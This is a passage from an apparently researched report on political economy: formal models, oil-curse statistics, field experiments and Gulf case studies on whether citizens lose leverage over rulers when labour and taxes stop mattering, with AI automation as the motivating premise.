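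Better defence would protect the elite. Suppose revolt succeeds only one time in ten, and failed rebels are left with nothing. The poor can then expect, on average, a tenth of the 40% of the economy that survives, or 4%, so even people who have only 5% no longer gain by revolting. On this account, automating soldiers and police matters more than automating offices and factories, and an elite would be in most danger when people had lost their jobs but could still revolt.

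The model also treats the poor as a single player. Acemoglu and Robinson set aside free-riding by assuming that people who don't take part can be excluded from the gains, and they ignore the problem that each person may wait for others to act first.

### Rulers whose income needs no labour

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, object that in Acemoglu and Robinson's model the elite cannot buy off only some of the poor. In their own model, a leader needs the support of a group of a certain size, the winning coalition, to stay in office. It might be a few generals in a dictatorship or about half the voters in a democracy. The leader rewards its members with private goods, such as contracts and luxuries, or with public goods that benefit everyone, and wants to stay in office while keeping as much of the remaining revenue as possible.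 As the coalition grows, private rewards have to go to more people, and public goods become the less expensive way to keep its support.

Other people can revolt, and their success depends partly on what the leader provides. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call things like a free press, freedom of assembly and easy communication "coordination goods". These make people more productive, which raises tax revenue, but they also help people organise against the leader.

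A leader facing revolt can therefore either provide more public goods, so that people have less to revolt about, or cut coordination goods, so that a revolt is less likely to succeed. Cutting coordination goods damages the economy, which matters much more to a leader who relies on taxes than to one who relies on what Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call free resources, such as oil income or foreign aid.

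As a simplified example, suppose a leader has revenue of 100, buying off the public costs 30, and suppressing coordination goods cuts tax revenue by 40%. If all 100 comes from taxes, the leader keeps 70 by buying people off and 60 by suppressing coordination goods, so the leader buys people off. If 90 comes from oil and 10 from taxes, suppression costs only 4 and leaves 96. On these numbers, suppression becomes the better choice for the leader once taxes on people's work fall below 75% of revenue, long before people are economically unnecessary.

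Income from AI would be a free resource in this sense if it did not depend on most people's work. The leader in the model would then have a better response to unrest than offering participation or living with the risk. The earlier formula for the gain from participation took the chance of successful resistance, *s*, as given, but here the leader can pay to reduce it. A credible threat of revolt, which wins concessions from the elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, may instead lead this leader to take away the freedoms people would need to revolt.

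In a numerical example, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that revolt threatens the leader only when the coalition has between 39 and 662 members. With a smaller coalition, the leader provides so few public goods that people cannot organise. With a larger one, people are content enough not to rebel. Within this range, the leader suppresses coordination goods if the coalition has up to 494 members and provides more public goods if it is larger. In their simulations, free resources typically widen the range of coalition sizes at which the leader faces a threat of revolt and make suppression more attractive.

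A leader who buys people off with public goods may have to give more next time, because those goods also make it easier for people to organise. A leader with a small coalition then has to satisfy both supporters who want private rewards and a public that wants public goods. Enlarging the coalition removes this conflict because both groups then want public goods, so democratisation can suit even the leader.

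This model does apply to democracies that already exist. Unless they are buying off a threat of revolt, leaders want a smaller coalition. In the example, coalition members become worse off as the coalition grows to 377 people, but better off as it grows beyond that. Members of a small coalition might therefore support a purge if they were sure of surviving it. Saddam Hussein exploited this kind of uncertainty in July 1979, days after becoming president of Iraq, when he read out the names of 68 alleged plotters at a meeting of leading officials. Guards escorted the accused out, and the remaining officials cheered. Members of a large coalition have more to lose if it shrinks, so they generally oppose making it smaller. They also receive much of the benefit from free resources as public goods, which fits Norway's use of its oil.

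This protection depends on the leader needing many supporters to stay in office, not on people working or paying taxes. In the model, the country's institutions determine how many supporters the leader needs. If a leader could stay in power by rigging elections and using machines to put down any protest, the coalition the leader needs would already be smaller than the constitution suggests.

### Rulers who are too secure or too insecure

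More leverage for the people is not always better for them. *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States* (Acemoglu 2005) models citizens who decide how much effort to invest in their work, and a ruler who decides how much tax revenue to spend on public goods, such as roads and courts, that make this work more productive. The ruler keeps the rest. Citizens can hide income from the tax collector at a cost, which limits how high the tax rate can go. The higher this limit, the stronger the ruler is relative to the citizens.

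Output falls to zero when a ruler can take either everything or nothing. Citizens invest little if they know the ruler can and will take almost everything, while a ruler who can take almost nothing spends little on public goods because there is little to gain from making the country richer.

The best ceiling depends on α, which measures how much public goods contribute to production compared with citizens' effort, and φ, which measures how quickly the returns to extra spending on public goods diminish. Citizens are best off with a ceiling of α/φ, output is highest at α/(φ(1 − α) + α), and the ruler prefers α. If α is 0.5 and φ is 2, these ceilings are 25%, 33% and 50%. The table gives long-run results for these values, with each column as a percentage of its maximum.

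| Tax ceiling | Output | Citizens' welfare | Ruler's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | 69 | 13 |
| 25% | 95 | 100 | 56 |
| 33% | 100 | 94 | 79 |
| 50% | 84 | 59 | 100 |
| 80% | 22 | 6 | 41 |

Citizens whose taxes are capped at 10% have more leverage than those whose taxes are capped at 25%, but they are about a third worse off because the ruler invests less. Even a selfish ruler would prefer a cap of 50% to one of 80%, since citizens who expect an 80% tax produce little to tax. Acemoglu finds the same trade-off when citizens limit the ruler by threatening to replace him instead of by hiding income.

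The trade-off changes when the ruler and citizens respond to each other's past behaviour. Citizens may then tolerate high taxes as long as the ruler spends enough of the money on public goods, and replace a ruler who breaks this understanding. Acemoglu calls this a "consensually-strong state" and thinks it best describes rich democracies. In such a state, making the ruler easier to replace increases spending on public goods. The arrangement works only if both sides are patient and trust each other, and if citizens can replace a ruler who cheats.

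The case for a balance of power depends on citizens' work being valuable. If a state owned productive AI systems that counted as part of its public goods, α would rise towards 1. At α = 0.9, with φ still at 2, citizens would prefer a ceiling of 45%, output would be highest at 82%, and the ruler would prefer 90%. The ruler would lose little by taxing people heavily because their effort would contribute little to output. A limit on the ruler's share would still benefit citizens, but it would no longer raise output much, so the ruler would have less reason to accept one.

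### Bargaining when leverage is about to fall

In all four models, the players know how much leverage people have or how often they will have it. If both sides can foresee a steady decline in that leverage, they face a problem that political scientists have studied mainly in relations between states. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explain how a shift in power can cause a war that both sides would prefer to avoid. The side growing stronger would like to promise restraint, but it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger, so the weakening side may fight while it still has a chance.

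Suppose a ruler and the people are dividing this year's income of 100 and all later income, worth 400. Fighting destroys 20% of everything, and the winner takes the rest. The people would have a 60% chance of winning this year, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 500 = 240 to them. From next year their chance falls to 10%, and fighting then would be worth only 0.1 × 0.8 × 400 = 32, so the ruler will never need to give them more than 32 of the later income. Even if he hands over all of this year's income, they get only 132 by keeping the peace, which is less than the 240 they could expect from fighting now.

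The people therefore fight, although both sides would do better by splitting the 500 equally. The ruler would get 250, compared with an expected 160 from a fight. But the people would have to receive at least 150 of their 250 in later years, when the ruler could refuse to pay.

The result depends on how far power shifts before the two sides can bargain again. If the people's chance of winning falls only to 50% next year and then stays there, fighting later is worth 160 to them. The ruler can prevent a fight by offering 80 this year and 160 afterwards. Powell argues more generally that fighting breaks out when the shift is large and fast compared with what the stronger side can give up today.

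People who lose leverage slowly, as in gradual disempowerment, may never reach a point where resisting is worthwhile, because at each stage the ruler can pay them enough to accept the next small loss. Those who accept the payments may also be older than the people who live with the result, and the young cannot bargain over losses that come after their leverage is gone.

Early bargaining helps most if people ask for things that will keep their value when their leverage is gone, rather than cash they may spend or promises the ruler can withdraw. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the vote is useful to the poor because it outlasts their ability to revolt. Clark and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about investors. If a government may come to depend on investors less, they have reason to withdraw their money now, and the government can persuade them to stay by setting up institutions that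 will bind it later. Norway's oil fund and Alaska's oil dividend are attempts to make commitments of this kind.

But a commitment works only if whoever made it will still lose by breaking it. If the threat of unrest stops an elite from abolishing elections, that protection disappears when people lose their leverage, so winning the vote early does not solve the commitment problem. A concession is more secure if other powerful groups would also lose by its removal, or if it spreads control of the courts, the army or the machines so widely that no one can easily take it back.

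Resisting early is also risky, because it may lead a ruler whose income doesn't depend on labour to suppress coordination goods sooner or replace unreliable soldiers and workers faster. It also requires people to agree that their leverage is about to fall, which is hard when experts disagree about how quickly AI will replace human work. Fearon and Powell mostly treat each side as a single player, but millions of people with different forecasts are unlikely to act as one.

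### If rulers care about their people

All these results assume that rulers care only about their own income or their hold on power. Suppose instead that the government in Clark and colleagues' game gives the citizen's gains a weight of *w* relative to its own, and that the benefit it took from her is worth *b* to her and 1 to the government. If she cannot leave, the government keeps her loyalty whatever it does, so it returns the benefit when *w* × *b* is above 1, a condition that does not depend on her leverage.

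A ruler who cares only a little about people will then still provide things that they value highly and that are inexpensive to provide. If he weighs their gains at one-fiftieth of his own, he would provide medicine that costs him 1 and is worth 60 to them. He would not give up control of the state if he lost 100 by doing so and they gained 1,000, because a fiftieth of 1,000 is only 20.

Goodwill does not remove all the conflicts in the models either. Acemoglu notes that his results are similar when policy gives some weight to citizens' welfare as well as the ruler's. Experiments can measure how much weight people give to others who cannot refuse them, though a student dividing a few dollars is in a very different position from a ruler. In the bargaining example, people would also have to judge how much later rulers, who may not yet be in power, will care about them.

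## Statistical studies and field experiments on oil revenue, taxes and accountability

If rulers who don't need their people's taxes give them less say, countries that live on oil revenue should be less democratic. Political scientists have studied these countries for decades without agreeing on whether oil has this effect, when the effect began, or what causes it. Experiments on taxes and government windfalls test smaller parts of the claim under better controlled conditions.

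### Rentier-state theory

Early twentieth-century economists used the term "rentier state" for European countries that lent money to foreign governments. Hussein Mahdavy gave the term its present meaning in a 1970 study of Iran, which defined a rentier state as one that receives substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. In 1987 Hazem Beblawi added that the state must receive the rents directly, and that only a few people generate them while the majority distribute or use them.

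On this definition, a government can live on rents without oil. It might charge for pipelines across its territory, collect canal fees, as Egypt does at Suez, or receive foreign aid. Money that migrant workers send home does not count, because it goes to families. Crop exports generally do not count either, since farming yields little rent, pays private owners and employs many people.

Giacomo Luciani, quoted in Gray's *Towards a Theory of ‘Late Rentierism’ in the Arab States*, argues that a state with enough income from abroad only has to allocate it. Growth at home does not add to its revenue, so it needs a policy for spending money but no economic policy. A state that lives on taxes can't ignore its economy, because it gets richer only when its people do.

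*Rentier State Theory 50 years on*, a review of the field, describes the resulting bargain as an exchange of economic benefits for loyalty. It cites the scholar Uriel Abulof, who calls such bargains "materially contingent and morally frail". People who comply with a government for the sake of a salary may never come to accept its decisions, and they may stop complying when the salary ends.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, distinguished three ways oil might keep a country undemocratic. One, which he calls the rentier effect, works through the government's budget. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in spending. It can also spend more on patronage and prevent independent groups, such as business associations, from forming and making demands.

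The repression effect is that oil pays for soldiers and police. The modernisation effect does not depend on what the government does. Economic growth usually gives people more education and moves them into industry and services, but growth from oil may not. Ross takes this idea partly from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argues that specialised skills strengthen workers' bargaining power against elites.

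These channels affect leverage in different ways. Repression lowers the chance that resistance succeeds, and a shortage of specialised skills leaves people with less to withhold. Low taxes leave people with less to refuse to pay, but also with less reason to complain. Few complaints may therefore mean that a ruler could safely ignore them, or only that the public has little to complain about.

Some specialists on the Middle East doubt the argument about taxes. John Waterbury found little evidence that taxation there had led people to demand an account of how governments used the money. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but these had not turned into pressure for democracy.

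### Ross's comparison of 113 countries

Most earlier research looked only at the Middle East, where nearly all governments were authoritarian whether or not they had oil. Ross used 2,183 yearly observations from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and measured oil by fuel exports as a percentage of GDP. He estimated how the score varied with fuel exports five years earlier, after allowing for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD group of rich countries, and the country's earlier score.

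Each additional percentage point of fuel exports as a share of GDP was associated with a score about 0.035 points lower. A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were about 45% of GDP, would lose 1.5 points. Equal reliance on other minerals would lower its score by 2.1 points.

The predicted harm is greatest in poor countries. Ross imagines a country of 20 million people discovering a field that produces $10 billion of oil a year. If income per person was $800 before the discovery, the country would lose 0.93 points over five years, even after counting the benefit that higher incomes tend to bring. If it was $8,000, the country would lose only 0.16 points.

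Exports of food and other crops did not have this negative association, which fits rentier-state theory. But farming needs many workers, and its profits mostly go to private owners, so the result can't show whether people keep more of a say because the economy needs their labour or because the state needs their taxes.

Ross tested each channel by adding a measure of it to his calculation. If oil works through low taxes, for example, its estimated effect should shrink once taxes are included. It shrank by 17% with taxes included, 7% with government consumption and 6% with military spending. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but did not have significantly more military personnel. Ross finds at least limited support for all three channels, but more than four-fifths of the association with oil remained in each test.

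Countries that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic a year later, but the association faded when Ross allowed two or three years. He infers that people respond to a tax rise immediately or not at all. He doubts that democracy causes the higher taxes, since voters dislike them. But tax evasion is lower in more participatory Swiss cantons, which suggests that democracies may find taxes easier to collect, so democracy could be causing the higher revenue.

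### Why following countries over time changes the answer

Ross reported in a footnote that the association with oil was no longer statistically significant when he repeated his main calculation with fixed effects, a method that compares each country with itself over time. The dispute that followed was about the same issue.

Suppose country A earns $5,000 per person from oil every year and always scores 20 out of 100 on democracy, while country B has no oil and always scores 60. Comparing the two shows a 40-point gap. A fixed-effects model subtracts each country's average from its yearly figures, so it uses only changes within countries, and A and B contribute nothing to its estimate because neither has changed. Excluding the gap avoids an error if it comes from something permanent about A, such as its colonial history, which could otherwise look like an effect of oil. But if oil did cause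 the gap, the model misses that effect.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argue that earlier studies covered periods that were too short and mistook permanent differences between countries for effects of resources. They also point out that reliance on resources depends on more than geology, since a dictatorship that ruins its other industries will rely more on oil even if it finds no new oil.

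*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) describes a study by Haber and Menaldo of resource wealth and democracy, with data beginning in 1800. Haber and Menaldo examined graphs of 53 countries that relied on natural resources. Democracy appeared to fall as resource wealth rose in 8 of these countries and to rise with it in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. In a fixed-effects analysis of 163 countries, they found a small positive association between oil income and democracy. They concluded that there was no general resource curse.

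Andersen and Ross object that the graphs compare oil states only with their own past. Suppose country A's democracy score rises from 20 to 30 as its oil income triples, while country B's rises from 60 to 85 without oil. Oil looks good for democracy if A is compared only with its own past, but A has fallen another 15 points behind B. Oil states became more democratic on average after the mid-1970s, but other countries moved further and faster.

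This objection is stronger against the graphs than against the analysis of 163 countries, which included countries without oil and accounted for worldwide trends. Haber and Menaldo also compared producers with countries in the same region that did not rely on resources. If oil does hinder democracy, there must be another reason these tests did not find that effect.

### A change around 1980

Andersen and Ross think the explanation is the choice of period. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person, in 2007 prices, before 1918. Only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Most years since 1800 therefore provide little information about oil, and including them can hide an effect that began recently.

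Until the 1970s, most of the profit from oil outside the West went to a few large international companies. Governments then renegotiated contracts and took over the companies' assets, with expropriations peaking between 1973 and 1976. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Two sharp rises in the oil price during the 1970s made that share worth much more.

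The table gives the average chance, in percent, that a country would become democratic in a given year. It uses two cut-offs for oil income per person to show the largest producers separately.

| Period | Cut-off for oil income | Countries below the cut-off | Countries above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | $100 | 1.67 | 1.74 |
| 1981–2002 | $100 | 3.70 | 1.56 |
| 1940–1980 | $500 | 1.66 | 1.90 |
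| 1981–2002 | $500 | 3.51 | 0.74 |

Small yearly differences add up. A dictatorship with a 3.70% chance of becoming democratic each year would have had a 56% chance of doing so between 1981 and 2002. At 1.56% a year the chance would have been 29%, and at the major producers' rate of 0.74% it would have been 15%. With the $100 cut-off, the yearly rate hardly changed after 1980 for oil states but more than doubled for other countries. Oil seems to have protected many rulers from a wave of democratisation that removed others.

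To check this, Andersen and Ross repeated the earlier fixed-effects analysis but let the effect of oil differ before and after a chosen year. With 1984 as that year, an additional $1,000 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by an estimated 0.29 points out of 100 in the following year and 1.45 points over five years. They prefer the longer interval because political institutions change slowly and because many oil states use savings funds to keep spending steady when revenue fluctuates.

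The estimate depends on the year chosen for the break. With a break at 1980 and outcomes measured one year ahead, the effect after 1980 is negative but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The effect is clearly negative for every break date tested from 1982 to 1990, but the break disappears if it is placed before 1976. Trying several dates makes it easier to find a pattern by chance, but the nationalisations were a reason to look at this period, and the pattern also appears with other measures and methods.

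The evidence that nationalisation caused the change is weaker. Andersen and Ross did not measure when each country took control of its oil, partly because the process often lasted five or ten years, and they say they cannot prove their explanation. Debt crises and the end of the Cold War also weakened many dictatorships in the 1980s, and if those without oil were hit harder, the same gap would appear.

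The effect is also modest compared with everything else that shapes a country's politics. Andersen and Ross calculate that oil income accounts for about 3% of the variation over time in producers' democracy scores after 1984, or about 4.5% if it affects only authoritarian producers. They add that, in other studies, oil prevents dictatorships from becoming democratic but has no average effect on democracies. This fits the formal models in which a ruler who already needs many supporters is less free to abandon them.

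Nationalisation changed who received the money from oil, but the industry employed few people before and after. If nationalisation made rulers more secure, it did so by giving them control of more income, without any comparable fall in their economies' need for workers. This supports the view that revenue gives people leverage, but it does not show what happens when a whole economy stops needing their labour.

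### Oil income and government revenue

Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, argue that much of the disagreement about the resource curse comes from poor data on government revenue. Rentier-state theory is about money a government receives without taxing its people, but many researchers have instead measured the value of a country's resources. Two countries might each produce $1,000 of oil per person. The first government might receive only $200 of that because a foreign company keeps most of it, while the second might receive $900 because it owns the oil company. The first government would need taxes much more than the second, even though their measured oil income is the same.

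Prichard and colleagues used new revenue data from the International Centre for Tax and Development to repeat the most convincing tests in earlier research. They found a large resource curse using a wide range of statistical methods, and they attribute it to changes in government revenue, not to resource income itself. This fits the idea that oil began to hinder democracy when governments took control of the profits.

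Even with better data, the direction of causation remains unclear. Taxes' share of revenue falls when a government finds oil, but also when tax offices stop working. A government losing control of its territory may become both less democratic and worse at collecting taxes, even without a new source of income.

Anar Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2014) combines 246 estimates from 29 studies. He finds a negative association between oil and democracy overall, but it varies between regions. Combining estimates makes the result less dependent on any one dataset, but it cannot correct a weakness that many of the studies share, such as mistaking permanent differences between countries for an effect of oil.

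Latin America is the clearest exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise. Dunning starts from the conflict over taxes in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. If the government has oil money, it can help the poor without taxing the rich as much, so the rich have less to fear from democracy. This matters most where inequality is high.

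The effect may also depend on how long a country has had oil. Treisman (2010) argues in *Oil and Democracy in Russia* that fears of an oil curse there are exaggerated, because even a large rise in mineral income has a limited political effect in countries with an established oil industry. Ross similarly estimates that each additional barrel does less harm as a country relies more on oil.

A ruler can also respond to people without becoming more democratic. Gray argues that the Gulf monarchies still need their people to tolerate them and that no amount of money gives a government unlimited power to repress. The monarchies have created weak legislatures, consulted people on some important decisions and tried to provide jobs for growing populations, while keeping elections from threatening the ruling families. Some of this opening came during the oil boom of the 2000s, when early rentier-state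 theory would have predicted less of it.

This matters for the compliance argument because calculating rulers who need people less would stop holding votes before they stopped consulting people. Measures of democracy that focus on how rulers gain office and what limits their power may miss much of this consultation. The statistical studies are therefore better evidence of whether oil-funded rulers share power than of whether they listen.

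### Extra money for elected mayors

Nobody can assign oil to countries at random, but Brazil's federal payments to municipalities come close to an experiment. They depend partly on population brackets, so a town just above a cut-off receives more than a nearly identical town just below it. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Brollo, Nannicini, Perotti and Tabellini (2013) compared towns on either side of these cut-offs, using federal audits of towns chosen by lottery. Larger payments led to more corruption and to less educated candidates for mayor.

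The result comes closer to testing the leverage premise than studies of what citizens want, because it shows how officeholders behave. But the mayors still needed voters. If voters are satisfied with services worth 80 and do not know the size of the budget, a mayor with a budget of 100 can steal 20, and one with a budget of 120 can steal 40, while voters see the same services. Brollo and colleagues' explanation is similar, in that a larger budget lets a mayor take more without looking less competent.

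Better information could help these voters because they can still remove the mayor, but it would not help people whose ruler had nothing to fear from them. The comparison covers only towns near the cut-offs, and their mayors answer to federal auditors and courts as well as to voters. It shows that unearned money can weaken accountability even when people keep the vote, but it does not show what happens when a ruler no longer depends on them.

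### Whether paying tax makes people demand more

Rentier-state theory also claims that citizens ask more of a government when they pay for it. Jonathan Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) tested this in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Of the 356 neighbourhoods in the study, a random selection received a door-to-door campaign to collect property tax. For most residents, it was the first time the state had registered them or they had paid a formal tax.

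The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%. The government also held public meetings and invited people to submit evaluations of its performance. People in taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points, or 31%, more likely to attend a meeting or submit an evaluation. Taking part cost the average person about a day's household income, so it was stronger evidence than a survey answer about what people would do.

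Payment alone is unlikely to explain the increase. If only the people who paid because of the campaign had responded, their participation would have had to rise by about 43 percentage points to raise the average by 5. Many people who did not pay probably responded too. Weigel finds signs that the campaign made the government look more capable, which would make taking part seem more worthwhile. A government that used oil money to register its people and provide visible services might have a similar effect.

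Laura Paler compared taxes with windfalls more directly in *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), an experiment with 1,863 people in Blora, a district of Indonesia. A public awareness campaign led some people to think the district's budget came from taxes and others to think it came from windfalls. Those in the tax group were more willing to monitor the government and take political action against its leaders. But people in the windfall group also cared about misuse when they learned more about how the government spent the money.

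In *Foreign Aid, Oil Revenues, and Political Accountability* (2021), de la Cuesta, Martin, Milner and Nielson report six experiments in Ghana and Uganda that compared people's responses to taxes, oil revenue and foreign aid. The source of the money made little difference to whether people wanted to hold the government to account. This may be because people regard oil revenue and aid as theirs too, and object to officials stealing either.

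The three studies contradict one another less than they seem to. Weigel's campaign sent tax collectors to people's homes, a much larger change than telling people that public money comes from one source or another. Paler's results suggest that taxes and windfalls have different effects partly because of what people know, and a government can hide oil revenue more easily than a tax that people pay themselves. The experiments make it plausible that taxation increases demands for a say, but they do not show that people stop caring how a government spends money they did not pay.

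These studies also leave the leverage premise mostly untested, because they measure what citizens do and not whether the government gives way. Higher attendance at a meeting does not necessarily change any decision. In Kananga, the government had reason to listen to those who came, since almost nine in ten owners in taxed neighbourhoods had still not paid. A government that did not need the tax could have held the same meeting and ignored what people said.

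A more direct experiment would make some local governments rely on taxes they collect and give others a fixed grant of the same size. Researchers could then have residents bring identical requests to both groups and record which governments acted on them. If the taxing governments acted on more requests, that would be evidence that depending on people makes officials more responsive, apart from any effect taxes have on how much people ask for.

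Even this would reveal little about a ruler who needed nothing. In the earlier illustration, resistance succeeded four times in ten, the ruler would lose 100 if it did, and offering participation left the ruler better off by 7. If successful resistance did only 50 in damage, the ruler would still gain 1 by offering participation, but at 25 the ruler would lose 2. An experiment that only reduced the damage from 100 to 50 would therefore find the ruler still willing to offer participation.

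## States that do not need their citizens' labour

Qatar is among the closest existing examples of a state that could do without most of its citizens' work and taxes. In 2023 oil and gas produced 39% of its output and 83% of its government's revenue, according to the International Monetary Fund's *Qatar 2024 Article IV Consultation* (2025). Taxes on the rest of the economy came to only 1.9% of GDP. Mining, which in Qatar is mainly oil and gas, employed 1.6% of workers in 2024, according to survey figures in Gulf Labour Markets and Migration's *Qatar*. Adding all manufacturing, which includes refining, brings the share to just under 7%. These figures are close to the rounded ones in the Kyunghyang Shinmun column.

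Qatar also relies on foreigners for most of its labour. Comparing these workers with Qatari citizens helps distinguish being useful to an economy from having leverage over the people who run it.

### Citizens and foreign workers in Qatar

| People in work, 2024 | Citizens | Foreigners |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 127,477 | 2,113,029 |
| Mining | 7,234 | 28,446 |
| Construction | 1,582 | 701,356 |
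| Private households | 0 | 169,205 |
| Health and social work | 9,748 | 98,185 |
| Public administration and defence | 66,701 | 47,085 |

Foreigners hold 94% of all jobs in Qatar. More than half of employed Qataris work in public administration and defence, and the World Bank's *Qatar* (2026) puts the share who work for the state or its companies at 82%. Only 55% of working-age Qataris have a job.

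A public salary in Qatar is partly a way of sharing out gas revenue. In 2023 the government spent 8.4% of GDP on pay, more than four times what it collected in taxes outside oil and gas, though some of that pay went to foreigners. The government can afford to be generous because so few people qualify. Its oil and gas revenue comes to about $250,000 a year for each Qatari aged 15 or over, compared with about $18,000 for each resident.

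Gas revenue can stop, as it did in March 2026, when attacks on Qatar's gas plants and disruption in the Strait of Hormuz halted production. The World Bank expected the economy to shrink by 5.7% that year, and the IMF by 8.6%. But Qatar's investment fund held assets worth more than twice the country's GDP in 2023, enough to pay for about seven years of government spending at that year's rate. Even a long interruption would not quickly make the government depend on its citizens' taxes.

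Foreign workers matter far more to production than citizens do, but have far fewer rights. They cannot vote, their permission to stay usually depends on a job, and they risk deportation if they strike. Qatar needs foreign workers as a group, but an employer can replace almost any one of them. Suppose a builder earns his employer $300 a month more than he costs, and finding a replacement takes two months. If he refuses to work, the employer loses $600. If training a replacement took five years, the loss would be $18,000. Builders could do much more damage by striking together, but the government can deport the organisers before a strike spreads.

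A government can even expel a whole workforce. At the time of the 1991 Gulf War, the Saudi government deported its Yemeni workers as part of its effort to contain dissent, as the political scientist Gwenn Okruhlik describes in *Rentier Wealth, Unruly Law, and the Rise of Opposition* (1999).

Citizens do not always receive a share of their state's oil wealth. Shia citizens in Saudi Arabia's Eastern Province worked in the oil industry, but the region had few schools and hospitals. The government spent oil money on developing it only after they rioted in 1979 and 1980, so the riots apparently won them spending that their work had not.

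Work gives people leverage only if they can withhold it together and are hard to replace quickly. Many workers are already easy to replace, so they would lose less leverage to AI than people with rare skills or strong unions would.

Qatari citizens, by contrast, receive large benefits although they produce little of the country's wealth. If machines took over the foreigners' work, the government would have no obvious new reason to cut those benefits. But it still relies on tens of thousands of citizens as officials and soldiers. Qatar is therefore good evidence about people whose labour the economy hardly needs, but much weaker evidence about people the state does not need at all.

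### Why rulers pay citizens they do not need

Fear of revolt is one explanation, and Gulf rulers' actions in 2011 support it. After uprisings removed the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of new spending, including money for housing and jobs. That autumn Qatar, which had seen no large protests, raised public salaries by 60% and military salaries by 120%, according to Benmansour, Constant and Sayre. The larger rise went to the military, whose disloyalty would have been most dangerous. The rises also made it harder for private companies to attract Qataris, which probably reduced citizens' part in production even further.

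In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2024) argue that some oil states are more generous than others because their rulers faced threats to overthrow the whole political system and used welfare to win people over. They start with Oman, whose rulers faced a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar in the 1960s and 1970s. They then test the argument worldwide by estimating how health, education and other outcomes changed after such threats in states with and without oil. In their account, people have leverage because they might rebel, whether or not anyone needs their work.

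Rulers' fear of unrest is a weaker explanation for why benefits continue in quiet years and reach people who threaten nobody. Rulers may also see oil as the nation's property and citizens as entitled to a share. Okruhlik reports that Saudis had come to regard benefits as a right of citizenship. That belief makes benefits harder to withdraw, because people are angrier about losing something they think is theirs. This sense of entitlement and rulers' fear of unrest can therefore reinforce each other.

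Kinship matters too. In Saudi Arabia, access to contracts and government jobs depended on family, friendship, region and branch of Islam, and the royal family married into other important families. This helps explain who became rich, but not why the state also gave ordinary citizens health care and cheap food.

In the Eastern Province, fear of more unrest fits the timing of the new schools and hospitals better than the other explanations do. The province's Shia residents were citizens long before the riots, so membership alone should have brought them these services earlier. Nor did they suddenly become closer to the royal family in 1980.

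### When the payments do not buy peace

In February 2011, a few days before planned protests, Bahrain's king granted every family 1,000 dinars, about $2,650. Tens of thousands protested anyway, many of them from the Shia majority, which has long complained of discrimination under the Sunni royal family. In March, Saudi and Emirati forces entered the country, and the government cleared the protesters' main camp. The government arrested opposition leaders, and employers dismissed thousands of people suspected of taking part.

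The political scientist Justin Gengler, in *Group Conflict and Political Mobilization in Bahrain and the Arab Gulf* (2015), argues that sectarian identity shaped Bahrainis' political attitudes more than their economic circumstances did. If he is right, money was unlikely to win over Shia who objected to their exclusion from power. The government could survive without their acceptance because resistance was unlikely to succeed. Few Shia served in the security forces, and allied neighbours sent troops to help suppress resistance.

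In *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, Cordella and Onder (2020) conclude that transferring a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, but transferring a small share can trigger it. A ruler who tries to buy peace as cheaply as possible may therefore provoke conflict. They also find that payments directly to people prevent conflict better than payments to regional governments.

Okruhlik goes further, arguing that oil spending can create opposition because people who get less resent it and people who get more can use the money to organise. When oil revenue fell in the mid-1980s, the Saudi government cut most construction but kept funding religious universities, hoping to strengthen its claim to rule. By the early 1990s a quarter of all students attended religious institutions, and the opposition that began there had computers, fax machines and libraries. These are coordination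 goods in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's terms, and the government was paying for them.

The Saudi government made a similar mistake with business. The royal family gave contracts and official posts mainly to people from Najd, the central region where it has most support. Many of the new businessmen and officials were relatives or friends. When the government tried to restructure the economy, they worked together to oppose the changes.

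In May 1991, 453 religious scholars, judges and professors petitioned King Fahd of Saudi Arabia for a consultative assembly, a fair judiciary and redistribution of wealth. Fahd cancelled two years of mortgage payments, at a cost of more than $1 billion, and cut the fee for registering a car from $280 to $80. His government also imprisoned influential scholars and carried out mass arrests. In 1992 he announced an advisory council of 60 members, but he appointed them and could dissolve the council. That July, 107 scholars signed a bolder petition. Fahd removed seven members of the country's highest religious body who did not sign a statement condemning it.

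Saudi citizens could therefore win concessions without funding the state. They got money and a limited hearing, but no control over decisions. Okruhlik concludes that opposition comes from a ruler's choices about spending rather than from oil income itself. Her cases are strong evidence against the idea that oil money makes people passive, but weaker evidence that opposition can force a ruler to share power.

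### Late rentierism

Gray uses the term "late rentierism" for Gulf states he calls "responsive but undemocratic". These states still live mainly on rents, but they have opened their economies to foreign investors and spend on sporting events, exhibitions and tourism to improve their reputation abroad. Foreign investors and visitors can take their money elsewhere, so a ruler has reason to care about their opinion even if citizens have no vote. But what investors want may not help citizens. Investors might value fast courts and reliable contracts while caring little about elections or free speech.

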